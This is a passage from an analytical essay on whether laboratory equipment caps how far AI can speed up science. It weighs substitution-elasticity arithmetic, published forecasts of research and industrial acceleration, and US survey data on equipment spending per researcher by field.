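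In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher gave a reason to expect the physical part to grow. He argued that scientists explore nature through instruments that reach only a certain temperature, energy or distance. Each level of instrument makes a limited number of important discoveries possible. Once scientists have made most of them, further thought about the same kind of data yields less and less, and they need an instrument that reaches further. The next level usually costs more than the last, so steady progress requires rising spending.

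If Rescher is right, a surge of AI work would bring a burst of discoveries from existing instruments, followed by a slowdown until the next generation of instruments arrived. Particle physics fits this account because higher energies have generally required larger accelerators, but DNA sequencing fits it badly because newer machines read far more DNA at a far lower cost. Rescher's argument is strongest for sciences that depend on reaching extremes, and gives less reason to expect a cap where progress comes from making a known measurement cheaper.

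A weak link may also get stronger. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI system that improves its own intelligence without limit. In their simplest formula, if greater intelligence speeds up the discovery of better physical methods even slightly, productivity at physical tasks also grows without limit, and the cap disappears. They doubt that so simple a formula is right. But the possibility means that essential physical tasks will cap the gains only if they also resist improvement by very capable AI.

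### No large speed-up, or a later one

People who stress bottlenecks expect quite different futures. Some doubt that AI will bring a very large acceleration. In *The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu), the economist Matt Clancy takes the sceptical side of a debate about whether AI that can do most cognitive work would cause a radical break with past growth. Benjamin Jones thinks a tenfold acceleration is unlikely unless AI can do most research tasks, though a small one would still matter a great deal. If productivity grew 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards would rise about 50-fold over 150 years instead of about 15-fold.

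In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) are more pessimistic, for reasons that have little to do with equipment. They describe a "production-progress paradox", in which scientists publish ever more papers without matching progress. Universities and funders reward quantity, and AI makes papers easier to write without necessarily making breakthroughs easier. If this is the main obstacle, building more laboratories would not remove it.

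Erdil and Barnett, by contrast, expect an enormous acceleration, with economic growth perhaps ten times as fast as today or more, but they disagree that it will begin with automated research. Thinking and experiments are complements, so in their view science will speed up greatly only after AI can also do the messy physical work. Even then, according to Epoch AI's essay, AI will help science mainly by automating work outside research, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. On this view, equipment limits the gains at first, but less so as machines take over construction and manufacturing.

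Erdil has since moved the date earlier but kept the same order of events. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy's opponent in the debate, told Patel in a 2025 interview that they expected human-level AI to take another three decades. By November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that AI would improve itself many times over within three years on a fixed stock of chips. That estimate concerns AI research, and it applies to chemistry or biology only to the extent that a shortage of experiments limits progress there in the same way.

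### Backlogs, prices and fields without laboratories

If equipment does cap the gains, AI should produce good hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, and the backlog should grow even when laboratories work at full capacity. A backlog alone is weak evidence, because anyone who can generate hypotheses with almost no effort will have more than anyone would bother to test. If scientists would pay to test even low-priority ideas, that would be better evidence of a shortage.

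The price of experimental time should also rise, because extra equipment adds more to output once thinking is plentiful. Where committees allocate instrument time for free, queues would grow instead. If prices stayed flat while AI work multiplied, that would count against the view, unless the supply of instruments had grown just as quickly.

The gains should also be largest in fields that need no laboratory. Benjamin Jones expects superintelligent AI to speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics. The gap between these fields should widen as AI improves.

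Cheap, capable robots would help show which kind of doubt is justified. If Erdil and Barnett are right, the robots should shrink the backlogs and let the laboratory sciences begin to catch up with mathematics. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, scientists would run many more experiments and publish many more papers, but their understanding would grow much less.

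## The view that better thinking needs fewer experiments

The ceilings in the growth models depend on how well thinking can replace experiments. Some people who expect AI to speed up science enormously believe that better thinking can replace a great many experiments, because human scientists rarely have time to plan each one, or study its results, as thoroughly as they could. If they are right, research labour can grow much faster than equipment and still produce a great deal.

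### Returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out this view in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks how much a given problem would benefit from more intelligence, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from more pilots.

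Amodei lists five possible limits on progress: the speed at which cells and animals grow, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits that restrict what people can do, and the laws of physics. Laboratory equipment comes under missing data rather than having its own entry. The example is particle physics, where physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, but expects most of the five limits to loosen over time as AI finds ways around them, for example by designing tests on cultured cells that replace tests on live animals.

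Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology because a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress. Most are methods for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as genome sequencing, advanced microscopes and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Amodei gives three reasons why more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters. Many could have come years earlier. And they often come from small projects that few people thought promising, so a lack of money was probably not the main obstacle.

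Amodei therefore forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after such AI arrives. The AI still needs laboratories, and it directs experiments by controlling robots or telling people what to do. Amodei is very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish. But many projects could run at the same time, so Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

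Running projects side by side gets around the delay but uses more equipment. If biologists pursue ten times as many discoveries at once, and each takes as much laboratory work as it does now, they need ten times as many laboratories. The forecast therefore requires far fewer experiments per discovery, rapid construction of laboratories, or both. It also depends on how fast the rest of biology moves. If half of all progress becomes ten times as fast and the other half stays at its present pace, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years' worth of progress, near the low end of Amodei's range. Reaching the high end would require faster follow-up work too, much of which is done at the laboratory bench.

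Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR. He says biologists had known of this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. In 1987, though, they had found only a repeated DNA sequence, and nobody knew it was connected to immunity. Researchers proposed that connection in 2005, after comparing the sequences with viral DNA that other laboratories had added to databases in the meantime. An experiment confirmed it in 2007, and the editing tool followed in 2012. Searching the databases more persistently might have saved some of those 25 years, but not all of them.

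*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), a reply on an economics blog, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because human failings and legal and institutional constraints will matter more than he thinks. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports a bolder forecast from Amodei, who told prospective investors in Anthropic in November 2026 that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. His 2024 essay had counted its timeline from the arrival of powerful AI and allowed that some rare cancers might persist. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the new timeline impossible.

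Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has a similar ambition. WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026) reports that he wants to end all disease through Isomorphic Labs, which raised $5 billion in November 2026 but had not yet tested a drug in people. Anthropic is buying equipment as it moves into laboratory work, a move described in SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026). This is more consistent with a future in which AI directs experiments than one in which it does without them.

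### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar forecast for technology as a whole. Their estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year comes from multiplying two trends: the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. To find how much effort would fit a century of progress into ten years, they use the formula

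$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The left-hand side is the growth rate of technology. They set λ at 0.75 to allow for researchers duplicating each other's work, so doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 68%. They set β at 2.4, which makes further progress harder as technology advances. With these values, research effort has to grow about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, far more than required.

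MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for experiments and equipment will reduce the gains, but not by enough to change their forecast. They point out that average progress does not depend on the slowest field, so a century's worth of progress could come from areas such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine and particle physics made none. They argue that if instruments were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. They also expect people to invest in more equipment. To allow for physical limits, they raise the growth in effort they think necessary from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

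That allowance is large enough only if thinking replaces equipment fairly easily. In their supporting calculation, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into cognitive work C and physical inputs P, which here include hands-on labour:

$$S = C^{0.7} P^{0.3}$$

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of one. If physical inputs stay fixed, cognitive work must grow about 9,300-fold instead of 600-fold, which is just within their allowance. But if the elasticity is below one, physical inputs must grow too. The table applies the constant-elasticity formula, again with a 30% share for physical inputs.

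| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible S with physical inputs fixed | Least growth in physical inputs for a 600-fold rise in S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no ceiling | none |
| 0.75 | 37× | 16-fold in ten years, or 32% a year |
| 0.5 | 3.3× | 180-fold in ten years, or 68% a year |

The forecast of a century of progress in a decade could still come true at an elasticity of 0.75, but not with today's laboratories. Better instruments could provide part of the sixteenfold increase.

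To account for experiments that have to run one after another, MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a formula in which progress speeds up only with the logarithm of research effort. Under this formula, a ten-million-fold increase in effort still raises technological growth more than tenfold, from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. But they concede that the case is no longer clear, especially if ideas also become harder to find.

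### Four ways to need fewer experiments

Better thinking can reduce the need for experiments in four ways, which do not all save the same thing.

| Mechanism | Does it save equipment? | Does it save time? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better experiments | Yes | Only if the experiments would have run one after another |
| Extracting more from each result | Yes | Yes, if existing data hold the answer |
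| Simulating instead of testing | Yes, for tests that researchers would otherwise have run | Yes, except for the final tests |
| Inventing better methods of measurement | Yes, once someone has built the new instruments | Yes, if the method detects an effect sooner |

The first mechanism can greatly reduce the number of tests. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds protects cells from a virus, and that each test takes three weeks. Testing the compounds one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, or nearly 29 years. A careful planner can find the compound with ten tests by giving each compound a different ten-digit binary number and preparing ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the compounds do not interfere with each other, the protective compound's number has a 1 for each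 mixture that protects the cells and a 0 for each that does not. All ten tests can run at once, so the answer arrives in three weeks. A laboratory with room to test all 1,000 compounds separately at the same time would also finish in three weeks, so the planner's method would use 99% fewer tests than that laboratory but take just as long.

Ten tests is also the minimum, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible patterns, too few to tell 1,000 compounds apart. Even a perfect planner needs a tenth test unless earlier knowledge rules some compounds out. AI systems can supply some of that knowledge. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), 22% to 35% of the proteins that the company's Claude models designed to bind to a target did so, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At those rates, a laboratory would test three to five designs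 per success instead of seven to ten, though the comparison is with typical projects, not with experts working on the same targets. *Google Antigravity* (Tian, Bileschi and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that find and rank possible antimicrobial peptides (small protein-like molecules that kill microbes) within hours. The agents speed up planning, but testing the peptides takes as long as before.

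Extracting more from existing data can save time and reduce the use of equipment, but analysis can't recover what the instrument didn't record. Amodei, who once collected data on proteins with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, notes that such data miss a lot, such as which type of cell a protein came from. If two explanations predict exactly the same readings, choosing between them requires a different measurement.

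Simulation can examine far more possibilities than any laboratory could. Google DeepMind's CellGemma model predicts how human cells respond to drugs. *New Google open model speeds cancer research* (Ortiz, 2026) describes how the company ran over a million simulations, covering nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs, to find ways to make tumour cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells can attack. Laboratory tests of the predictions gave promising results. The shared microscope, at 100 experiments a year, would need 10,000 years to run a million tests. But no laboratory would have run them all, so the simulations saved far fewer experiments than their number suggests.

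Choosing experiments, analysing results and running simulations get more out of the instruments that laboratories already have, but a better method of measurement raises the limit on how much they can measure. The cost of genome sequencing, for example, has fallen by several orders of magnitude in about two decades.

New methods can also shorten experiments by detecting an effect earlier. Amodei suggests that reliable biological markers of ageing would let researchers test anti-ageing drugs much faster than by waiting for people to grow old. Scientists would first have to check that a marker predicts how long people live. That takes decades with new volunteers, but much less time if they can use blood samples kept from earlier studies.

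### Why some scientists achieve so much more than others

Both forecasts draw on the observation that a few scientists achieve far more than the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that exceptional researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times as productive as their peers. If those peers had the same equipment, then ability can make up for a great deal of equipment. But neither Amodei nor MacAskill and Moorhouse compare researchers with equal equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention citations and salaries as measures, but these also reflect fame and access to good laboratories.

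Luck alone is unlikely to explain why some people make several major discoveries. If 30 such discoveries were distributed at random among 10,000 laboratory heads, the chance that anyone would make two is about 4%. Unequal access to resources is a better alternative explanation. A scientist who makes one major discovery usually gets a larger laboratory, better students and earlier use of new instruments, all of which make a second discovery more likely. Credit also tends to go to whoever finishes first. If a rival would have made the same discovery six months later, the winner's talent brought it forward by only six months.

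Breakthroughs from small projects are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose 1,000 small projects each have a 1% chance of a breakthrough and ten large ones each have a 20% chance. On average, small projects produce ten breakthroughs and large ones produce two, even though a large project is twenty times as likely to succeed. Getting those ten breakthroughs also required equipment for all 1,000 small projects. If the successes came from good judgement, AI could skip most of the 990 failures and save the equipment they used, but if they came from luck, AI would need as many attempts as people do.

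A better test would compare researchers who have the same equipment, which a facility could arrange by allotting equal instrument time by lottery. Following the winners over several projects would help separate skill from luck, since those who were only lucky should not keep doing well. In AI research, *TasteVal* found a 1.38-fold gain from harder thinking, which is far short of hundreds-fold. But it compared one model at two levels of effort, and the difference between an ordinary researcher and a brilliant one may be much larger.

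## The view that laboratories will grow as fast as needed

If better thinking can replace only some experiments, science will need many more laboratories to make full use of abundant AI work. Some people accept this and still expect science to accelerate enormously, because they think companies and governments will build the laboratories. As AI lowers the cost of thinking, more money should go to instruments, and AI that directs workers and controls robots should make instruments faster and cheaper to build. Laboratories could start moving money to instruments now, but a fixed budget limits how many they can buy. Faster building could add far more capacity, but it depends on robots far more capable than today's.

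### Why cheap thinking makes an instrument more valuable

In the earlier example, ten scientists with one microscope produce 100 results a year. The table shows how many results a second microscope would add with ten scientists and with a hundred.

| Elasticity of substitution | Added with ten scientists | Added with a hundred scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 152 |
| 1 | 41 | 131 |
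| 2 | 46 | 90 |

The second microscope adds more when more scientists can use it, even if they can easily do without it. Suppose it costs as much as 50 results are worth. At every elasticity in the table, the laboratory would buy it for a hundred scientists but not for ten. If many laboratories made the same calculation, they would bid up the price of microscopes, giving makers a reason to open new production lines. This assumes that a result keeps its value as results become plentiful. If that value halved, the purchase for a hundred scientists would still pay at elasticities of 0.5 and 1, but would only break even at zero and lose money at 2.

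### Moving a budget from salaries to experiments

A laboratory with a fixed budget of $10 million a year might spend 60% on salaries, leaving $4 million for instruments, space, reagents and animals. If AI took over most of the thinking and the laboratory cut its spending on research labour, human and AI together, to 10%, it would have $9 million for experiments, 2.25 times as much as before. Even if thinking became free, experiments could get at most $10 million, 2.5 times the original amount. A laboratory that started with only 30% of its budget in salaries would gain much less, because its spending on experiments would rise from 70% to 90% of the budget, an increase of just 29%.

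If research labour costs a hundredth of what it did, the remaining $1 million buys almost 17 times as much labour as the original $6 million did. Under the constant-elasticity formula, a laboratory would choose this split if the elasticity were about 0.43, and it would produce about 4.2 times as many results as before.

The amount of equipment may grow more slowly than spending on experiments. If every laboratory tried to buy at once and prices doubled, $9 million would buy only what $4.5 million bought before, a gain of one eighth. Building up a stock also takes time. If the laboratory spent all the money on durable equipment that loses 15% of its value a year, it would have about 1.7 times its original stock after five years.

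Spending in AI research has already shifted from salaries towards equipment. In June 2023 the researcher Carl Shulman told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that Google's DeepMind had spent more on salaries than on computing for experiments, but that spending on computing had recently grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts Anthropic's expected costs for 2025 at about $9.7 billion. Computing for research and training accounts for $4.1 billion and running models for customers for $2.7 billion, which leaves about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Cheap AI thinking also seems to increase the demand for experiments. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that OpenAI's researchers run more experiments now that they have AI agents.

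The same shift may be harder in other sciences. AI companies sell what their research produces and can use the same chips for an experiment one day and for customers the next. A company that buys an electron microscope has fewer ways to earn the money back. The shift in AI research also began before agents did much of the work, so agents were probably not its main cause, but it shows how quickly a field can re-equip when investors expect a return. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in Anthropic's spending on computing at fourfold a year.

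### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Once a laboratory has moved most of its budget to experiments, it needs a bigger budget or cheaper equipment to run many more. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could provide both by making the whole physical economy grow much faster. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If that took five years, output would double about every 18 months. Next, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology, these robots and factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. The last stage is manufacturing with atomic precision. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that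 doubles every week.

Shulman describes how AI might direct workers with no training. Each worker wears a smartphone on a headset, and the AI watches through the camera and explains each movement. Shulman thinks employers pay skilled workers mostly for their knowledge and only a little for their manual work, so a good enough coach could make almost anyone a skilled builder. These workers would convert car factories to make robots, much as American industry converted to making weapons in the Second World War. The car industry makes over 60 million cars a year, and Shulman estimates that the same mass of machinery would make a billion human-sized robots. At 1.5 tonnes per car, that allows 90 kilograms per robot.

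Shulman reckons that growing this fast could raise capital costs tenfold. A company normally spreads the price of a factory over about ten years of production, but if industry is to double in a year, the factory has to pay for itself almost at once. He expects mass production, better designs and the disappearance of wages to make up for the higher costs, so that the stock of robots doubles in less than a year at first and later in a few months.

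Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, bases a similar estimate on industrial statistics. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, along with records of the equipment and buildings each one owns. If an economy made only one kind of machine, the calculation would be

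$$g = v - d$$

where v is the number of new machines that each existing machine helps to make in a year, d is the fraction that wears out, and g is the growth rate. If v is 0.9 and d is 0.1, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year and doubles in a little over ten months. With hundreds of industries, Binder has to find the mix in which they all grow together and none runs short of inputs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this.

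Binder estimates a doubling time of about a year. The economy grows far more slowly today because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

| Estimate | Conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robot factories, today's physical technology | About a year |
| Shulman | Robots building robots | Under a year, then months |
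| Binder | Today's production methods, all output reinvested | About a year |
| Binder | The same, with half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Binder | No fossil fuels, today's costs | Close to two years |

In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder also lets manufacturers adapt their methods to robots and arrives at four to eight months.

These estimates agree partly because they all assume that AI and robots can do nearly all the work. In *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, Binder acknowledges that the earlier parts of the series assumed this, and asks whether anyone would know which machines to build to replace human workers. Robots have been assembling other robots in an unlit factory at the Japanese company FANUC since 2001, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots*. This has not led to runaway growth, presumably because people still do much of the work of making parts, putting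 up buildings and running the factories that buy the robots.

A doubling time of one year also applies to an economy that has already turned to heavy industry. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, and the first doubling of electricity generation about four. Meanwhile, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise. Laboratories need many of the same motors, electronics and builders, so their equipment could become more expensive in the years when AI work first became abundant.

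### Suppliers, permits, technicians and public money

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine objections to the idea that AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast, including regulation and production bottlenecks. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman cites the paper to argue that many of the usual objections hold only if one assumes implausible numbers. But those numbers are for the whole economy, which could grow very fast while a small industry such as instrument making lagged behind.

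Some instruments depend on parts that only one or two companies make. The best-known case is ASML, the Dutch company that supplies all the machines used to print the most advanced chips. Shulman replies that companies like ASML could expand much faster, but hold back because they would lose heavily if demand fell. If demand were assured, they would invest more, and suppliers that now make unusual parts in very small numbers could switch to mass production. He notes that some makers of complex products have grown 30% or 50% a year for many years, which raises output tenfold in six to nine years. Growth at that rate would be fast for microscopes, but far slower than the growth in AI work.

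Input-output tables can also miss a shortage of this kind. When a reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* suggested that chip production might slow everything down, Binder doubted it but accepted that a larger sector in the data could hide such a bottleneck. Larger sectors could also hide shortages of detectors or specialised lenses.

Permits slow building even when money and parts are available. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while most factories take one or two years. Shulman expects some countries to attract builders with lighter rules, as the United Arab Emirates has done, because the profits would be enormous. Binder adds that if a country refused, its rivals would grow richer and stronger. Their argument may apply better to research than to manufacturing. A country can send experimental results abroad at almost no cost, so a few permissive places could run experiments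 for the rest of the world.

A shortage of skilled technicians looks easier to overcome, if AI coaching works as well as Shulman hopes. Binder points out that automation needn't be complete. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. This assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining task. Someone who used to prepare reagents may not quickly learn to perform surgery on a mouse, even with an excellent coach.

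Publicly funded science fits the argument least well. An agency that funds ecology or particle physics earns nothing extra when an instrument becomes more productive, so its equipment budget need not rise. Universities also fund some posts to train students, and may not want to spend that money on instruments instead. Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest most of what their machines produce because they will be competing with one another. Such competition could lead them to fund laboratories that develop drugs, materials or weapons, but it gives little reason to build telescopes. Research capital might therefore grow very quickly in some fields and hardly at all in others.

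### Where the three views part

People who agree that thinking will become cheap can still disagree about whether to expect a ceiling, fewer experiments or more laboratories, because they may have different fields in mind. A field that spends little on equipment has more room to grow without new laboratories. Budgets partly show how much equipment each field uses.

They also disagree about how easily researchers can replace equipment with other inputs, which determines how fast laboratories need to grow. By the earlier arithmetic for fitting a century of progress into ten years, laboratories would have to double about every 30 months at an elasticity of 0.75 and every 16 months at 0.5. Binder's yearly doubling would be fast enough in both cases, but American research capital has grown by 3.4% a year over the past half century, which would be far too slow. Much therefore depends on how fast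 people can build laboratories and whether funders will pay for them.

Some delays would remain even with unlimited equipment. Shulman takes this objection more seriously than most, and his example is that nine people cannot produce a baby in one month. He replies that researchers can run many experiments at once, use simulations and study people who are already old, and he has not found a delay that would stop fast industrial growth. But industry can grow without the result of any particular slow experiment. A robot factory can copy itself before anyone knows whether a new drug adds five years to people's lives, while medical researchers may have to wait years to find out.

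## How much equipment scientists use in each field

Capital intensity is a field's research capital per scientist, or its yearly equipment spending per scientist where nobody has measured the capital stock. It varies widely between fields, but also with what one counts. American universities spent 3% of their research budgets on equipment in fiscal year 2024. For biology, the physical share could be anywhere from 3% to nearly half, depending on how one treats reagents, buildings and overheads.

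### What counts as equipment

The fullest figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the US government agency that gathers data on research. NCSES (2025) surveyed 925 universities and colleges about their spending in the 2024 fiscal year, which for most of them ended in June 2024. The survey counts as equipment only movable items above the price at which a university records a purchase as a lasting asset. This includes a mass spectrometer and the cost of its delivery and setup, but not a clean room built into the laboratory, because the survey leaves out construction and renovation. Reagents fall under "other direct costs", together with travel, consulting, tuition waivers and fees for using computers.

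In NCSES's *Response summary for Question 13, capitalization thresholds*, 564 of the 650 universities set the price limit for counting a purchase as equipment at $5,000, but a few set it as low as $500 and one sets it at $300,000. With a $5,000 limit, a laboratory can spend $80,000 on twenty $4,000 freezers that it will use for years, and none of that money is counted as equipment.

These figures also cover only what universities buy in a year, whereas scientists work with everything bought earlier that still runs. Economists estimate this stock by adding each year's purchases to what remains of the older equipment:

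$$K_t = 0.85\,K_{t-1} + I_t$$

Here K is the stock, I is the year's purchases, and 0.85 reflects the 15% yearly loss of value that Growiec and colleagues assume. NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population* (R&D is research and development) lists the purchases since 2010. With a rough estimate for the equipment that universities already owned, the formula gives a stock of about $17.5 billion in 2024, nearly five times that year's purchases of $3.6 billion. The calculation ignores inflation, and a single rate of 15% is crude because a computer server may be obsolete in five years while a good optical microscope can last for decades.

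The number of scientists is uncertain too. Universities employed 394,534 researchers in 2024, but many of them did research only part of the time. NCSES's *Headcount and FTEs of R&D personnel at higher education institutions* puts their combined work at 209,336 full-time equivalents. Equipment purchases came to about $17,200 per full-time equivalent, or $9,100 per researcher employed. NCSES estimated part of the full-time-equivalent total because nearly a quarter of institutions did not answer that question.

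Universities employed the equivalent of 204,708 full-time technicians, almost one for every researcher. Some of them prepare samples and operate instruments, which AI would need robots to do. Others write programs and analyse data, which AI can already do. The survey puts both groups in one category, so it doesn't show how many technicians do each kind of work.

### Biology under four definitions

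Universities spent $20.8 billion on biological and biomedical research in 2024, including $653 million on equipment. *Washington Update*, published by FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, lists 58,155 doctoral students, 20,245 postdoctoral researchers and 8,187 other non-faculty researchers with doctorates in 2021. That makes 86,587 people, not counting the professors who lead the laboratories.

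| What counts | Amount | Per person | Share of yearly research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment bought in the year | $0.65 billion | $7,500 | 3% |
| Equipment, supplies and other direct costs (rough) | $5.2 billion | $60,000 | 25% |
| The same plus indirect costs (rough) | $9.8 billion | $113,000 | 47% |
| Stock of equipment (rough) | $3.2 billion | $37,000 | not a yearly cost |

The two middle rows assume that other direct costs and indirect costs take the same share of spending in biology as in all university research. Both rows include more than physical research inputs. Other direct costs cover conference travel as well as reagents. Indirect costs pay for infrastructure and support services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research*, so they cover administrators as well as laboratory buildings. The share of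 spending that goes to physical inputs must lie between the first row and the third.

Using a different count of biologists changes the result less. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate* counts 100,650 people with doctorates in the biological, agricultural and environmental life sciences working at educational institutions in 2023. This group includes professors but not doctoral students. Universities bought $878 million of equipment in the matching fields, or $8,700 per person. Adding doctoral students would lower this to roughly $5,500.

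The definition matters most for the ceiling on output. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is one divided by the share of whatever stays fixed, so the three yearly shares in the table correspond to ceilings of about 32, 4 and 2 times present output. The lowest ceiling applies only if buildings, reagents and support services all stay fixed. Labs can buy reagents quickly, so for the first few years the fixed share is probably smaller, covering instruments and space but not everything that experiments use up.

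### Universities field by field

The equipment figures in the next table come from NCSES's *Imputed amounts for total and federally financed higher education R&D equipment expenditures*, and the research totals come from its breakdown of university spending by field. Cell biology is part of the biological sciences, clinical medicine is part of the health sciences, and particle physics is part of physics.

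| Field | Equipment bought, 2024 | All research spending, 2024 | Equipment's share | Equipment bought per full-time researcher (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | $20 million | $1,165 million | 1.8% | $10,000 |
| Computer and information sciences | $162 million | $3,956 million | 4.1% | $23,000 |
| Chemistry and materials | $332 million | $4,008 million | 8.3% | $47,000 |
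| Biological and biomedical sciences | $653 million | $20,770 million | 3.1% | $18,000 |
| Health sciences | $519 million | $38,513 million | 1.3% | $8,000 |
| Astronomy and astrophysics | $48 million | $1,079 million | 4.4% | $25,000 |
| Physics | $238 million | $3,107 million | 7.7% | $43,000 |
| All fields | $3,603 million | $117,554 million | 3.1% | $17,000 |

The survey counts researchers for each university but not for each field. The last column therefore assumes that research spending per full-time researcher is the same in every field, at the average of $562,000 a year. In chemistry and materials, equipment made up $332 million of the $4,008 million spent on research, or 8.3%, and 8.3% of $562,000 is about $47,000.

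That assumption is certainly wrong for some fields. Mathematicians use few materials and need few technicians, so they probably cost less than average. If they cost half as much, the figure for mathematics falls to $5,000. NCSES also had to estimate 49% of equipment spending in mathematics, because some universities gave totals without a full breakdown. The figures for chemistry and physics would still be well above the figure for mathematics after any reasonable correction, because equipment takes more than four times as large a share of those fields' budgets.

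The low figure for the health sciences is a poor measure of how much clinical trials depend on physical inputs, because it covers only movable equipment and leaves out patients, hospital space and nurses. The computer science figure has a similar gap, because the survey groups usage fees for rented computing with travel and supplies. A department that rents computing by the hour could train large models every week and appear to own almost no equipment.

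The table is most misleading for astronomy and particle physics. The survey excludes work that university staff do at outside institutions unless the money passes through the university's accounts, so it misses most large telescopes and accelerators. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion, more than nine times what American universities spent on all astronomy research in 2024 and about 200 times what they spent on astronomy equipment.

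CERN gives a rough idea of the true cost in particle physics. It spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year and serves more than ten thousand visiting scientists, or roughly 100,000 francs per visitor. That includes the salaries of CERN's own staff, but it still suggests that a particle physicist depends on at least twice as much shared equipment as the table gives for physics. In the United States, federally funded research centres run many of the big machines. These centres had the equivalent of 39,054 full-time researchers in 2024, according to NCSES's *Headcount and FTEs of R&D personnel*. The university figures exclude these researchers and their instruments.

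Floor space gives a partial check on the ranking. The physical sciences have about 3,300 square feet of research space for every $1 million of research spending, biology about 2,900, mathematics 1,600, computer science 1,300 and the health sciences 1,000. These figures divide the 2023 areas in NCSES's *Science and engineering research space in academic institutions* by 2024 spending. Mathematics ranks above computer science because offices count as research space and mathematicians have small budgets. The order is otherwise similar to the one for equipment, but biology looks considerably more dependent on its laboratories. Biologists need room for incubators, freezers and animals even where no single item is very expensive.

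### Companies and their contractors

American companies spend about six times as much on research as universities do. They spent $722 billion in 2023, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, and $765 billion in 2024, according to SSTI's *Useful Stats*. Company accounts also separate materials from travel and other costs, which university accounts don't. The table below uses data from NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* and covers the $681 billion of their own money that companies spent on domestic research in 2023.

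| Type of cost | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, stock awards and temporary staff | 450 | 66% |
| Materials and supplies | 37 | 5% |
| Depreciation of equipment, buildings and other assets | 24 | 4% |
| Equipment charged as a cost at once | 11 | 2% |
| Leased facilities and equipment | 11 | 2% |
| Contract research, services and all other costs | 148 | 22% |

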